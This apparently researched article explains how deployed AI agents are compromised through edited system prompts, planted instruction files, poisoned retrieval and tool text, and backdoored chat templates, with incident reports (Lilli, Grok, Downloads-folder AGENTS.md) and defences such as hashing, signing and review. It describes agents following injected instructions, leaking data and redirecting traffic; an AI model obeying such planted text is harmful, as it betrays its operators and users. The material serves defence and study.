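# How AI Agents Are Compromised After Deployment: Prompt Templates, Retrieval Sources and Tool Integrations

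## How an agent can change while its model stays the same

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools in a loop. The model outputs a request for an action, such as a search or an email, and a surrounding program performs it and returns the result. The model then requests another action or stops. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to text, and ordinary use does not change them. The agent's behavior depends on both the weights and the context, which is all the text the model receives for one call: instructions, conversation, retrieved passages, tool definitions and tool results. Anyone who can change that text can therefore change how the agent behaves without changing the model.

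Attackers reach the context of a deployed agent by three routes. The first is prompt templates, which are stored instructions with slots that the program fills in at each run, along with the formatting code that ships with many models. The second is the retrieval corpus, the collection of documents that the agent searches for passages to add to its context. The third is tool integrations, when the operator (the company or person running the agent) connects a new tool or a tool's provider updates an old one. The agent may have worked well for weeks before an attack, and that record is often the operator's best evidence that the agent works properly.

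### One run of a support assistant

Suppose a company runs an assistant that answers customers' questions. The assistant has one tool that searches the company's manuals and policy pages and another that sends email. A customer writes that the company has charged her twice for one order.

The program fills in the slots in the stored prompt template with details such as today's date, the customer's name and the refund limit. The result is the system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions and goes before the customer's message. The program also adds a tool definition for each tool, with a name, a plain-language description and an input format. The model reads these definitions as text, and they can be more prominent than an operator might expect. According to Anthropic's *Define tools*, a documentation page for developers using its Claude models, the programming interface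 builds one combined system prompt, with the tool definitions before the operator's own system prompt.

A chat template then turns all the parts into the exact text that the model receives. The template is a small program, usually shipped with an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download). According to Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, it takes a list of messages, each labelled with a role such as system, user or assistant, and returns a single sequence of tokens (word fragments), often with special control tokens that mark the structure.

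On the first call, the model outputs a request for a search on duplicate charges. The search tool converts the query into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, finds the passages whose numbers are closest, and returns the best few as a tool result. (Some designs search before the first call and paste the passages into the prompt.) On the second call, the model receives everything again, including the system prompt and tool definitions, because it keeps nothing between calls. It then outputs a request to send an email explaining the refund. The email tool returns a success message, and on the third call the model ends the run. By then the context contains text from at least five sources: the publisher of the chat template, the company's developers, the people who wrote the policy pages, the makers of the tools, and the customer.

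| Component | Who can write it | When the agent reads it again | Who normally reviews a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat template | The model's publisher, or anyone who repackages the model | At every call, from the copy loaded with the model | Often nobody at the operator, since it arrives with the model |
| System prompt | The operator's developers, and anyone with write access to the place that stores it | At every call; the stored template at each run or each restart, depending on the program | Code reviewers if it lives in the code repository; perhaps nobody if it lives in a database or settings page |
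| Retrieved passages | Everyone who can add or edit a document in the corpus | At every search, once the index includes the new text | The document's owner, who checks it for human readers |
| Tool definitions | The tool's provider | When the program fetches the tool list again | The operator, typically once, at approval |
| Tool results and incoming messages | Whoever controls the data behind the tool, and anyone who can write to the agent | At every tool call or message | Nobody, since they come into being during the run |

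Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *SoK: The Attack Surface of Agentic AI*, sort such components by trust. They count the system prompt and the index of a company's own documents among the parts that the whole system's security depends on, and they treat user input, outside content and tool output as hostile. This division is hard to maintain for the support assistant, because a support corpus tends to fill up with old tickets, supplier manuals and text that staff have pasted from elsewhere. A store that the operator regards as its own therefore ends up containing text written by outsiders.

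The third column of the table matters because a change takes effect when the agent reads it, which may be long after someone made it. Many agents find their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for discovering and calling external tools. Clients used to have no way of knowing how often a server's tool list changed, so an MCP proposal added an expiry period to the list. In MCP's Python library, a client keeps a stored copy until that period runs out or the server sends a notice of change. But in July 2026 a user of the coding tool Cursor reported, in *MCP: notifications/tools/list_changed not acted on mid-session*, that its command-line version ignored such notices until the session restarted. A revision of the protocol that month, Model Context Protocol (2026), removed protocol-level sessions and stopped tool lists from varying between connections. This makes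 it easier to tell what a server is offering, but two agents can still be using different versions of the list at the same time.

### Why the model cannot keep instructions and data apart

The assistant should obey the system prompt, help the customer and treat the policy pages as information. Nothing in the token sequence enforces this. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) expresses the problem as *F*(*p* ‖ *d*), where the program joins a prompt *p* and data *d* into one string and runs the model *F* on it. An adversary can write instructions into *d*.

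Prompt injection exploits this by putting instructions in text that the model should treat only as data, so that the model follows them. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker has no access to the agent and plants the text where the agent will later read it. If the agent reads email, the attacker can do this by sending one message. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Barracuda had found phishing emails built to manipulate AI assistants as well as their human users.

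Database software once had a similar flaw and largely overcame it. In SQL injection, text typed into a web form became part of a command in SQL, the database query language. Programmers fixed this with parameterised queries, which set the structure of the command before any outside text is added, so the database never interprets that text as a command. The same fix is not available for prompt injection. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a parser can use SQL's grammar to tell code from data, but natural language has no grammar that makes this possible. David C goes further in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, arguing that the model has no internal distinction between data and instructions and only predicts the next token, and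 that the flaw may never be fully curable.

A chat template labels which text came from the user and which from a tool, but how the text sounds can override the label inside the model. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) wrapped identical web text in each of five role labels and trained a simple classifier to recognise the label from the model's internal activity alone. They then relabelled the users' text in 200 real conversations as tool output. In four open-weight models, the classifier still rated this text 76–88% "user" and at most 20% "tool".

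This carries over to behaviour. Ye and colleagues ran 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, using one fixed command in many framings. The attack success rate, the share of trials in which the attacker achieves the goal, was 2% where the injected command registered least as user text and 70% where it registered most. An attack success rate therefore depends on the set of attacks as much as on the model. *The Framing Gap* (2026) reports that an older model, OpenAI's gpt-4o of 2024, resisted every attack in a standard set but complied in up to 100% of trials when the experimenters reworded the request for the same leak.

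Better training can lower these rates. Whether it could bring them to zero is a question that Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, answer in the negative, for models that process trusted and untrusted text through the same internal representations. Part of their proof concerns how well any judge could tell, from the representation alone, which source a piece of text came from. If both sources are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is

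½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 when the two sources produce identical distributions of representations and 1 when the distributions never overlap. At a TV of 0.9 the best judge is wrong 5% of the time, and the error disappears only at exactly 1. At the model's input overlap is certain, because a common word such as "the" maps to the same vector whoever wrote it. Deeper in the network Pant and colleagues have to assume it, and this is the step a critic would press. The measurements by Ye and colleagues make the assumption plausible, at least for the models they examined.

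The theorem sets no lower limit on how rare failures can become, and it does not apply to designs in which a separate program decides which tool calls go through. But it does undercut the common practice of relying only on markers and warnings to set off outside text. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes such markers as useful engineering that does "not create a hard security boundary". David C advises planning for the worst case, which he equates with giving the attacker direct access to the agent's tools. With the support assistant's tools, a stranger could search the company's documents and send email in its name.

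### Three ways in which good behaviour ends

The simplest way to change an agent without changing its model is to replace another component. An employee edits the refund policy page, or the maker of the email tool publishes a new version with a different description. In conventional software, a good defence against silent replacement is the cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file. Changing a single character yields a different fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same one. *SoK: A Taxonomy of Attack Vectors and Defense Strategies for Agentic Supply Chain Runtime* (Yang, Yang et al., 2026) contrasts this with how agents work. Developers whose program uses the numerical library numpy can choose one exact file, identified by its hash, before deployment. An agent gathers documents and tools while it runs, and many of them did not exist when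 the operator approved the system.

Hashes cannot reveal a payload (the harmful content) that was already present when the agent was approved, because the files have not changed since. The payload stays inactive until its trigger occurs. The trigger might be a date, a phrase in a customer's message (some chat templates can carry such a condition), or the first question to which a planted document is the closest match. Chu (2026) notes in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* that attackers can install a payload weeks before it acts. The survey covers 116 papers up to April 2026, and none of the benchmarks in it tests attacks that build up across sessions or lie dormant until a trigger. Published attack success rates therefore mostly describe attacks that work immediately.

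In the remaining way, nobody makes a malicious change, but a new component that is harmless in itself makes an existing one dangerous. *The Framing Gap* lists three ingredients of a data leak: something confidential in the context, untrusted text that the agent reads, and a tool that acts on the outside world. The support assistant has had the last two since its first day. While its documents are all public, an injected instruction can do little worse than make it send a foolish email. Then the company connects a tool that looks up customers' billing records, so that the assistant can settle disputes without a human. The tool works as described, and a reviewer who examined it alone would rightly approve it. But a message that was only a nuisance the week before can now extract a customer's payment history. Chu notes more generally that harm to and through agents can come from a combination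 of individually authorised actions.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose the support assistant has completed 2,000 runs without a harmful act. If each run fails independently with the same probability *p*, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The largest *p* still compatible with the record, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n* for large *n*,

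because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 2,000 runs the bound is 0.15%. At 1,000 runs a day that still allows 1.5 failures a day. Three clean weeks, or 21,000 runs, bring it down to about one failure a week.

With short records the allowance is enormous. Taneja and Weber (2026), in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, who work for Pheo, a company that makes controls for agents, examined the common rule of letting an agent act alone after ten clean approvals. Ten successes cannot exclude a failure rate of 25.9%. (For so small a number the exact formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/10), replaces 3/*n*.)

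The calculation also holds only if somebody would have noticed a failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a 2007 guide to assessing the harms of medical treatments, advises readers who see zero reported harms to check how thoroughly the investigators looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. If the company's staff would spot only half of the assistant's harmful emails, 2,000 apparently clean runs are consistent with a failure rate as high as 0.3%. And if an employee read each email before it went out, the record shows how well the assistant and the employee performed together.

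The bound holds only while the components and inputs stay the same. Once someone replaces a tool or adds the billing lookup, the bound no longer applies, because the 2,000 runs tested a different system. A dormant payload is worse because it can cause failures without any further change to the components. Suppose the phrase that triggers it appears by chance in one message out of 100,000. The probability that 2,000 runs all miss it is 98%, and even after 21,000 runs it is 81%. The bound of 0.15% was correct for ordinary customers, but an attacker who knows the phrase can put it in every message, and the failure rate on those messages may be close to 100%.

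More testing before approval does not solve this problem. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) proves that no finite assessment can rule out an attacker who leaves the system's behaviour unchanged until approval, can detect approval, and keeps access afterwards. Before approval, the evaluator sees exactly the behaviour a clean system would show. A stricter test supports a stronger claim about the behaviour it covered, but the agent's later behaviour has to be addressed by continued monitoring or by limits on what the agent can do.

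## Changed system prompts and instruction files

Standing instructions are the easiest part of an agent to change because they are plain text and operators want to adjust them often. Where the operator keeps the text determines how quickly an edit takes effect and how many people could have made it.

Many developers write the system prompt into the program's source code. As with any other software change, a colleague usually reviews an edit to the prompt, automated tests run, and the company releases a new version. This is slow, and the people who know best what a support assistant should tell customers are often not programmers. Companies therefore tend to move the prompt into a database and let staff edit it on a settings page. If the program fetches the prompt at the start of each conversation, an employee who rewrites the refund rules changes every conversation that starts afterward,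 without a release and often without a test.

A company with many agents may keep their prompts in a shared library, a service from which each agent fetches its prompt by name. The agents often fetch the version with a label such as "production", so moving the label to another version changes all of them at once. Coding agents, which write and run software on a developer's computer, also read instruction files, commonly named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, in the folder where they start. An edit to such a file affects everyone who has fetched the new copy, starting with their next session in that folder.

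An attacker can reach stored system prompts and instruction files through a flaw in the application or a compromised third-party library. In *System Prompt Poisoning*, Guo and Cai (2025) describe another route, intercepting traffic between the program and the model, which changes the text the model receives but leaves the stored prompt intact.

### Write access to Lilli's prompts

Staff at the consulting firm McKinsey use an internal AI platform called Lilli to chat, analyse documents and search the firm's research. In February 2026 CodeWall, a start-up that sells automated security testing, ran its own AI agent against the platform. According to CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, the agent found public documentation for more than 200 endpoints (addresses that other programs can send requests to), and 22 of them required no login. One of the 22 wrote users' searches to the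 database.

The endpoint's programmers had protected the values in each request with parameterised queries, the standard defence against SQL injection. But the program pasted the request's field names straight into the SQL command. D'Angelo notes in *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure* that parameterised queries do not protect table and column names the way they protect values. CodeWall's agent injected SQL through the field names and, guided by the database's error messages, was receiving live data after fifteen attempts. CodeWall says the agent took two hours to gain full read and write access. Its founder, Paul Price, told The Stack that the run cost $20.

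Lilli's system prompts were in the same database. CodeWall wrote that an attacker could have rewritten them with a single database command, but it did not report rewriting any. Several accounts, including Wharton's *Two Early 2026 AI Exposures* (2026), report 95 writable system prompts. CodeWall itself counted 95 "configs" across 12 types of model, under a heading that covers both prompts and model settings, so the number of prompts is uncertain.

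CodeWall reported the flaw on 1 March, and by its account McKinsey closed all the open endpoints the next day. McKinsey's *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026) confirmed the vulnerability and reported a fix within hours. It said an investigation supported by an outside forensics company had found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorised party accessed client data or confidential client information. That finding does not establish whether anyone had edited a prompt during the more than two years Lilli had been running. Wharton's article advises companies to ask after any such breach whether someone altered the model's behaviour, which a conventional investigation of stolen data may not examine.

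Parts of CodeWall's account are disputed. The security analyst Kiledjian (2026), in *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform. Here's what holds up*, finds the vulnerability credible but objects that the post contains no screenshots or other proof, and that it doesn't clearly separate what the agent could have reached from what it retrieved. He also doubts the two-hour timeline, since extracting data through blind SQL injection is typically slow. In CodeWall's favour, Price told The Stack that McKinsey's staff had proofread and amended the post before publication.

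Changing the prompts would have required write access to them, and there is little public evidence that the attack provided it. The vulnerable endpoint added rows to a table of searches. An attacker who injects into such a command may be able to change rows in another table, depending on whether the database accepts a further command in the same request and what rights the program's account has. CodeWall may well have checked both, but it published no details. Storing prompts as editable rows in an application's database is a design fault either way because, as D'Angelo points out, anyone who can write to the database can then change the model's behaviour without touching the code.

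### The edit to Grok's prompt

On 14 May 2025, somebody changed a prompt for Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI that replies to posts on the social network X. That day, Grok began answering questions about baseball and other unrelated subjects with remarks on "white genocide" in South Africa. Users noticed within hours and shared the replies.

xAI posted its explanation on X the following day. At about 3:15 in the morning, Pacific time, someone had made an unauthorised change to the prompt, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI already had a review process for prompt changes, and the person had circumvented it. The company did not name the person, but this was an insider's edit. xAI announced that it would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, the code-sharing site, add checks to stop employees from changing a prompt without review, and set up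 a round-the-clock team to deal with bad answers that its automated systems missed.

Grok was a chatbot, so the damage was limited to what it wrote. An agent with an edited prompt can also send emails and issue refunds. The change to Grok was discovered quickly partly by luck, because Grok answers in public to a very large audience and the new instruction produced replies that had nothing to do with the questions. If someone had altered Lilli's prompts so that it slightly favoured one kind of investment, each consultant would have seen a few plausible answers in private.

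### Edits that are hard to notice

Guo and Cai's study concerns edits of this quieter kind. They define system prompt poisoning for a model *M* that itself stays the same. If *s* is the original prompt and *s′* the changed one, the change is an attack when there is some non-empty set *X* of user messages such that

*f*_M(*s′*, *x*) ≠ *f*_M(*s*, *x*) for every *x* in *X*,

where *f*_M is the model's response. The definition is very wide. *X* may contain a single message, and a legitimate change to the refund limit satisfies the formula just as well as an attack does. The missing ingredient is permission, and no comparison of outputs can supply it. A defender has to know who approved the text.

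Guo and Cai tested four kinds of poisoning on five models, the newest from January 2025. The five tasks were rating the emotion in a sentence, spotting spam, finding vulnerabilities in code, judging logical arguments and comparing decimal numbers. They graded each combination as highly, partly or not effective but gave no success rates, so the study shows that the poisoning can work but not how often.

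The simplest edit was a plain instruction, such as to lower every score or to treat all code as free of vulnerabilities. It was highly effective on every model and every task. This result probably still holds for newer models, because a model trained to follow its system prompt tends to follow a changed one too. An instruction to score sentences more negatively also doesn't break any safety rule that would make the model refuse.

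Wrongly labelled examples in the prompt had a narrower effect, mostly on messages that resembled them. In Guo and Cai's tests, the effect was greater in conversations where the model also received its earlier answers than in single exchanges, because each skewed answer became another bad example.

The remaining edit used examples with correct answers but faulty reasoning. Suppose a prompt explains that 9.8 is greater than 9.7 because 8 is greater than 7. A reviewer who checks only the answer will pass this example. But it treats the digits after the decimal point as a whole number, so a model that copies the method will put 7.18 above 7.8, because 18 is greater than 8. Guo and Cai found that this edit was typically effective on models without step-by-step reasoning training, moderately effective on large reasoning models and weak on a small one. The large reasoning models often worked out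 the correct steps, then wavered when those steps conflicted with the example.

Users could do little to protect themselves. In a test on one model, DeepSeek-V3, asking it to think step by step did not remove the effect. In the arithmetic task, the user had to spell out the correct procedure in detail, which someone relying on the tool for the answer can seldom do. When searching for vulnerabilities, the model was still heavily affected even if the user hinted at which kinds to look for.

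### Planted instruction files

An attacker may not need to edit a coding agent's existing prompt, because the agent will accept a new file with the right name. Forever Security, a company that sells monitoring for AI agents, reported such a case on 22 October 2026 in *Markdown Is the New Executable*. According to the report, its software stopped a coding agent on a customer's computer from installing a package already known to be malicious. The instruction to install it came from an AGENTS.md file written to look like ordinary engineering notes. The file was in the Downloads folder, and nobody knew how it had got there.

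Forever Security suggests a plausible route. A web page can make the browser save a file to Downloads without the user clicking anything, and the page's author chooses the file's name and contents. Operating systems stop downloaded programs from running until the user approves them, but a text file does not trigger that check because it is harmless until a coding agent starts in the folder and reads it as instructions. When the news site BleepingComputer tried a demonstration page, Chrome, Edge and Firefox saved the file by default and showed a notification, while Brave asked first (David, 2026, *AGENTS.md in Downloads*). It is not known whether an attacker used this route against the customer.

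People often seem to start agents in their Downloads folder, to tidy it or to work on something they have just saved. Forever Security reports that about half of its customers run a coding agent there. *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Code reads AGENTS.md files in the working folder and every folder above it, unless a CLAUDE.md takes precedence. An AGENTS.md file planted in Downloads can therefore also affect a project unpacked into a subfolder.

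Forever Security then ran the attacker's file, unchanged, on OpenAI's coding agent Codex in an isolated virtual machine. Codex carried out the instructions in more than 90% of attempts. It also registered a tool server in its own machine-wide settings, so the change would have applied to later sessions in any folder. David adds that most of the trials used a harmless stand-in that opened a calculator, and the researchers ran the real package only once. The 90% figure is therefore good evidence that Codex followed the file, but weaker evidence about the real package, which a model might recognise by name and refuse.

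For Claude Code, the researchers wrote a different file, a CLAUDE.md meant to change the setting that determines which server receives the agent's requests. This succeeded in about half of the attempts. The requests then went to the researchers' server with the user's login token, which let the researchers act as that user. They managed to run code in about a fifth of the attempts. Cornelißen reports that Claude Code normally needs the user's approval for such a change and often refused to make it. The figures for the two products can't be used to rank them fairly because the files and goals differed.

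This kind of redirection was already in circulation by May 2026, when *Beyond source code* (Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra, 2026) described two unrelated settings files that sent Claude Code's traffic to third-party servers. Both files had been submitted to VirusTotal, Google's malware-scanning service. The operator of such a server can read the prompts and source code that pass through it, and could plausibly send malicious instructions back. Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra warn that conventional scanners, which look for known patterns of malicious code, often find nothing in such files because they are valid settings or ordinary prose.

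Attackers can also use a file without a special name, such as the README, the introductory document that comes with most software. Developers routinely ask agents to set up a project by following it. In tests covered by Help Net Security's *Hidden instructions in README files can make AI agents leak data* (2026), instructions hidden in READMEs led agents to send sensitive data to outside servers in up to 85% of cases.

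Operating systems already label files that a browser has downloaded, and use the label to decide when to ask the user before running a program. A coding agent could check the same label and ask before following a downloaded instruction file. Forever Security therefore concedes too much when it argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch because an agent that follows the AGENTS.md in its folder is working as its makers intended. Until agents check the label, users can follow Cornelißen's advice to start them only in the main folder of a project they know, use an empty folder for quick jobs, and leave the approval prompts on.

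### Checking that the prompt is the approved one

Chu presents a theorem that a control at one layer of an agent cannot detect an attack confined to another layer. For example, a filter on customers' messages never examines the system prompt, so it would miss an edit there. An edited prompt eventually shows in the agent's outputs, as Grok's did, but a check on the prompt itself can catch the edit before the first bad answer.

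The basic check is pinning. When the company approves a template, it records the template's hash. The program recomputes the hash each time it loads the text and refuses to run if the two differ. The recorded hash has to be stored where someone who can edit the prompt cannot change it. In a system like Lilli's, a hash in the same table as the prompt would have given no protection, because an attacker could have overwritten both. Checking at each load matters because a job that compares hashes only at midnight would miss a prompt that was changed at nine in the morning and restored at five.

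Digital signatures solve the storage problem more neatly. The release system signs each approved template with a private key, and the agent's program checks the signature with the matching public key. Someone with full control of the database still cannot produce a valid signature for new text. But they can restore an old template whose signature is still valid, perhaps one from before the company added a rule against disclosing addresses. The signature should therefore cover the version number and the agent's name as well as the text, and the program should reject any version other than the current one.

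None of this covers text that changes between storage and the model, through interception or a compromised library. For that the company has to check what it actually sends, and here the slots get in the way. Suppose the support assistant's template reads:

"Today is {date}. The customer is {name}. You may refund up to {limit} without approval."

When the assistant serves Ana Ruiz and then Ben Cole, the two finished prompts differ only in the name, but their hashes are unrelated. With 10,000 customers a day, one unchanged template can produce 10,000 different hashes daily. If an attacker adds a sentence to the template, the hashes will also be new, so a new hash doesn't distinguish tampering from normal use.

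The way out is to record the template and the slot values separately. Let *T* be the approved template, *v* the values for this run, *r* the function that fills them in and *S* the text that the program sends. A separate checker, preferably at a gateway through which every request to the model passes, fills in the approved template itself and tests whether

hash(*S*) = hash(*r*(*T*, *v*)).

If the two agree, the prompt consists of the approved template and these values, and nothing else. The values then need checks of their own. The refund limit should match a hash on a short approved list, and the date should be today's. The customer's name has no approved hash, since new customers arrive all the time, so the company can only compare it with the customer's record and restrict its length and characters. Each check catches something different:

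| What happened | Hash of the stored template | Refilled template against the text sent | Checks on the slot values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone edits the template in the database | Differs | Differs | No sign |
| A compromised library adds a sentence after filling the slots | Matches | Differs | No sign |
| Someone raises the refund limit in a settings table | Matches | Matches | Limit is not on the approved list |
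| A customer enters an instruction as her name | Matches | Matches | Caught only if the rules on length and characters exclude it |

Hashing the values also lets the company keep a record of each run without storing customers' names in another log. A plain hash of a name is easy to reverse by trying likely names, so the log should use a keyed hash, which nobody can compute without a secret key. The checker needs the real values, so it has to check each request as it passes through.

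An exact match at the gateway confirms only what leaves the company, which may differ from what the model receives. A hosted model's provider may rearrange the request, as Anthropic does with tool definitions, and an open-weight model's chat template still has to process it.

### Reviews, logs and alerts

A hash can confirm that the running prompt is the approved one, but people have to decide what to approve. Two-person review is meant to stop anyone from releasing a prompt alone. A written rule is not enough, because one person bypassed xAI's review process in May 2025. The release system should sign a template only after a second person has approved it, and the agent should refuse unsigned templates so that an edit that skips review can't take effect.

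Databases can record every write if the operator sets them up to do so, so Kiledjian is right that CodeWall's claim that a modified prompt "leaves no log trail" is too absolute. The log should go to a separate system where the application can add entries but not edit or delete them, because an attacker who controls the application could otherwise erase the record of the change. Each entry should contain the old text, the new text, the account that made the change and the time.

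If every legitimate edit goes through the release system, the company can use such a log to set a precise alert for any write to the prompt table without a matching release. An unmatched write is either an attack or an employee taking a shortcut, and the company wants to know about both. If staff regularly fix prompts by hand in emergencies, harmless edits will keep triggering the alert until someone turns it off, so urgent changes need a quick official route.

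A planted instruction file has no earlier version to compare with, so the agent should load only files on an approved list that records each file's location and hash. Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra recommend that companies define which agent-facing files a code repository may contain and check them automatically before anyone merges a change. NVIDIA suggests using security software on developers' computers to protect AGENTS.md files and watch for unexpected changes. An approved list would have stopped the agent from loading the file in Downloads, but it doesn't protect against malicious instructions in a README, which the agent opens as part of its task.

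### When the editor has permission

An employee who is allowed to change prompts can get past every check described so far if a colleague approves the change. The release system signs the new text, the hashes match, the log shows a normal release and no alert goes off. The colleague may approve the change without realizing it is malicious. Many careful readers would miss the change in Guo and Cai's example with the decimal numbers, and a busy reviewer of a four-page prompt looks mainly at the lines that changed.

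Testing the prompt helps more here than reading it. Before each release, the company can run the new prompt on a fixed set of reference tasks with known good results. If these include comparing 7.8 with 7.18, the faulty reasoning has a good chance of showing up. But an insider may know the tasks and write an edit that doesn't affect their results, so someone else should choose the tasks and keep some secret.

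xAI's decision to publish Grok's prompts brings in reviewers whom no insider can select. It is an option mainly for operators whose prompts contain nothing confidential, and outsiders can check only the published text, which may differ from the text that is running. For everyone else the log remains. It cannot prevent an authorised edit, but it identifies the person who made it and preserves the previous version, so the company can restore the old prompt and work out which runs used the bad one.

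## Hidden instructions in chat templates shipped with models

The prompt checks described so far end when the operator's program hands over its text. If the operator runs an open-weight model on its own machines, the text then passes through the chat template, which adds the model's control tokens. The operator rarely writes this template, and whoever packaged the model could have changed it. Operators that use a hosted model don't have this problem, because the provider keeps the template on its own servers.

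### How outsiders come to control the template

Every model family has its own control tokens and its own way of arranging messages, tool definitions and reasoning. A model that receives text in another family's format gives worse answers or fails, so a program that runs many models needs the right template for each. GGUF, a file format for running models on ordinary computers, solves this by storing the template in the model file with the weights. Developers write most templates in Jinja2, a small programming language with conditions and loops, because a template must also handle optional features such as tool calling.

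The companies that train models typically publish the weights at full precision, which takes more memory than most computers have. Other people then quantise the weights, storing each number less precisely, and upload the smaller version as a GGUF file. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) counted about 180,000 repositories of such files in April 2026 on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing open-weight models. Anyone can download one of these files, replace its chat template with standard tools without changing the weights, and upload the result. GGUF files carry no signature linking the template to the model's original publisher, and users tend to take a high download count as a sign of safety.

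### A template that changes nothing until the trigger appears

Fogel and colleagues describe a downloaded model as a pair (*θ*, *C*), where *θ* stands for the weights and *C* for the chat template, a function that turns a conversation *m* into the text the model reads. The attacker leaves *θ* alone and replaces *C* with *C′*. If *u* is the latest user message, *τ* the trigger phrase and *π* the hidden instruction, then

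*C′*(*m*) = *π* ‖ *C*(*m*) if *u* contains *τ*, and

*C′*(*m*) = *C*(*m*) otherwise,

where ‖ places *π* in front as a system message, ahead of the operator's own system prompt. In the code this takes fewer than ten extra lines, in a template that may have hundreds.

Ordinary tests miss the hidden instructions because the template adds them only when the trigger appears. Without the trigger, the altered and original templates produce identical text, and the same weights respond to it in the same way. An evaluator could compare the two models on a million questions that lack the trigger and find no difference. Passing such tests is therefore as weak as evidence of safety here as it is for any other dormant payload. The attacker can also choose a trigger phrase that the intended victims are likely to type anyway, and then never has to contact the agent.

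Input filters miss the hidden instruction because they inspect the user's message and the retrieved documents before the template adds it. The trigger may already be in the message, but it looks like an ordinary phrase. A filter placed after the template could detect the instruction, but only on calls that contain the trigger.

### Accuracy with and without the trigger

Fogel and colleagues ran each model under four conditions, using the original or the altered template, with or without the phrase that asks for care. This let them separate the effect of the hidden instruction from any effect of the phrase alone or of a flaw in the altered template. The hidden instruction was to give wrong but believable answers. They tested 18 open-weight models from seven families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on 500 factual questions per condition, for 36,000 answers in all.

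With the original template and no phrase, the models answered 89.6% of the questions correctly on average. Adding only the phrase, or only the altered template, changed accuracy by an average of 1.7 percentage points. Accuracy fell to 14.8% when both were present. The wrong answers were plausible: when asked what Nikola Tesla's father had planned for him, one model answered medicine instead of the priesthood.

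Larger models mostly obeyed more reliably. In the Llama 3 family, triggered accuracy was 19% for the smallest model and 0.2% for the largest, and the Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families showed the same trend. Fogel and colleagues link this to better instruction-following, but say they have not established the cause. Two newer models fit the trend less well. Triggered accuracy was 30% for Qwen3-8B and 68% for Qwen3-4B. Most of the 18 models date from 2024, so the averages describe an older generation. But newer models are likely to obey too, as with an edited system prompt.

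In another experiment, the hidden instruction was to include a web address chosen by the attacker in the answer. No model did so without the trigger. When the trigger was present, the average success rate was 90% for a visible address, 81% for one in a comment hidden from readers, and 67% for an encoded one.

The researchers then repeated the work on three models with four inference engines (programs that load and run a model file): llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang. Triggered accuracy stayed below 10% in all twelve combinations. They conclude that changing the engine offers no protection, which is slightly too strong. According to the documentation of *ggufdoctor*, a tool that checks GGUF templates for faults, Ollama replaces a template that closely resembles a known one with its own version. This could discard a small alteration, but Ollama recognised only one of the ten real templates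 in the tool's test set.

### Agents that run on a poisoned template

A hidden instruction can make an agent take actions as well as write something false. Fogel and colleagues measured this with two existing test environments. In AgentDojo, an agent carries out users' tasks in simulated bank, office, Slack and travel accounts while an attacker tries to make it do something else, such as send money to the wrong account. Agent Security Bench gives agents in ten roles their normal tools plus one that belongs to the attacker, and the attack succeeds if the agent uses that tool. The experiments totaled 3,868 runs across both environments.

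| Model | AgentDojo, with trigger | Agent Security Bench, poisoned template, no trigger | Agent Security Bench, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-8B | 61% | 3.5% | 83% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 69% | 15% | 34% |
| Qwen3-8B | 19% | 7% | 16% |

On AgentDojo, the attack success rate without the trigger never exceeded 0.8%. On Agent Security Bench, the rates without the trigger overstate the modified template's effect. GPT-OSS-20B picked the attacker's tool in 17% of runs even with the original template, apparently because the tool's description sounded useful, and the trigger roughly doubled that rate.

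Qwen3-8B's low figures are weak evidence of resistance. In 46% of the failed AgentDojo attacks, its reasoning dealt only with the user's task. In another 28% it ran out of space before it acted, and in 15% it garbled the attacker's account number. The other two models also received a more explicit version of the hidden instruction, so the AgentDojo column does not rank the three models fairly.

In these tests, GPT-OSS-20B with the poisoned template completed 51% of users' tasks on AgentDojo when the trigger was absent and 34% when it was present. An operator who tracks completed tasks might notice this drop if the trigger occurs often enough to lower the average.

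The defences that come with the two environments hardly helped. AgentDojo's defence puts delimiters around tool results so that the model can treat them as data. This made no measurable difference because the hidden instruction is in the system message, outside the delimiters. On Agent Security Bench, delimiters left Mistral-8B's attack success rate at 79%, and repeating the user's task after each tool result left it at 82%. A warning to ignore other instructions lowered the rate to 36%, but the agent then completed none of its ordinary tasks.

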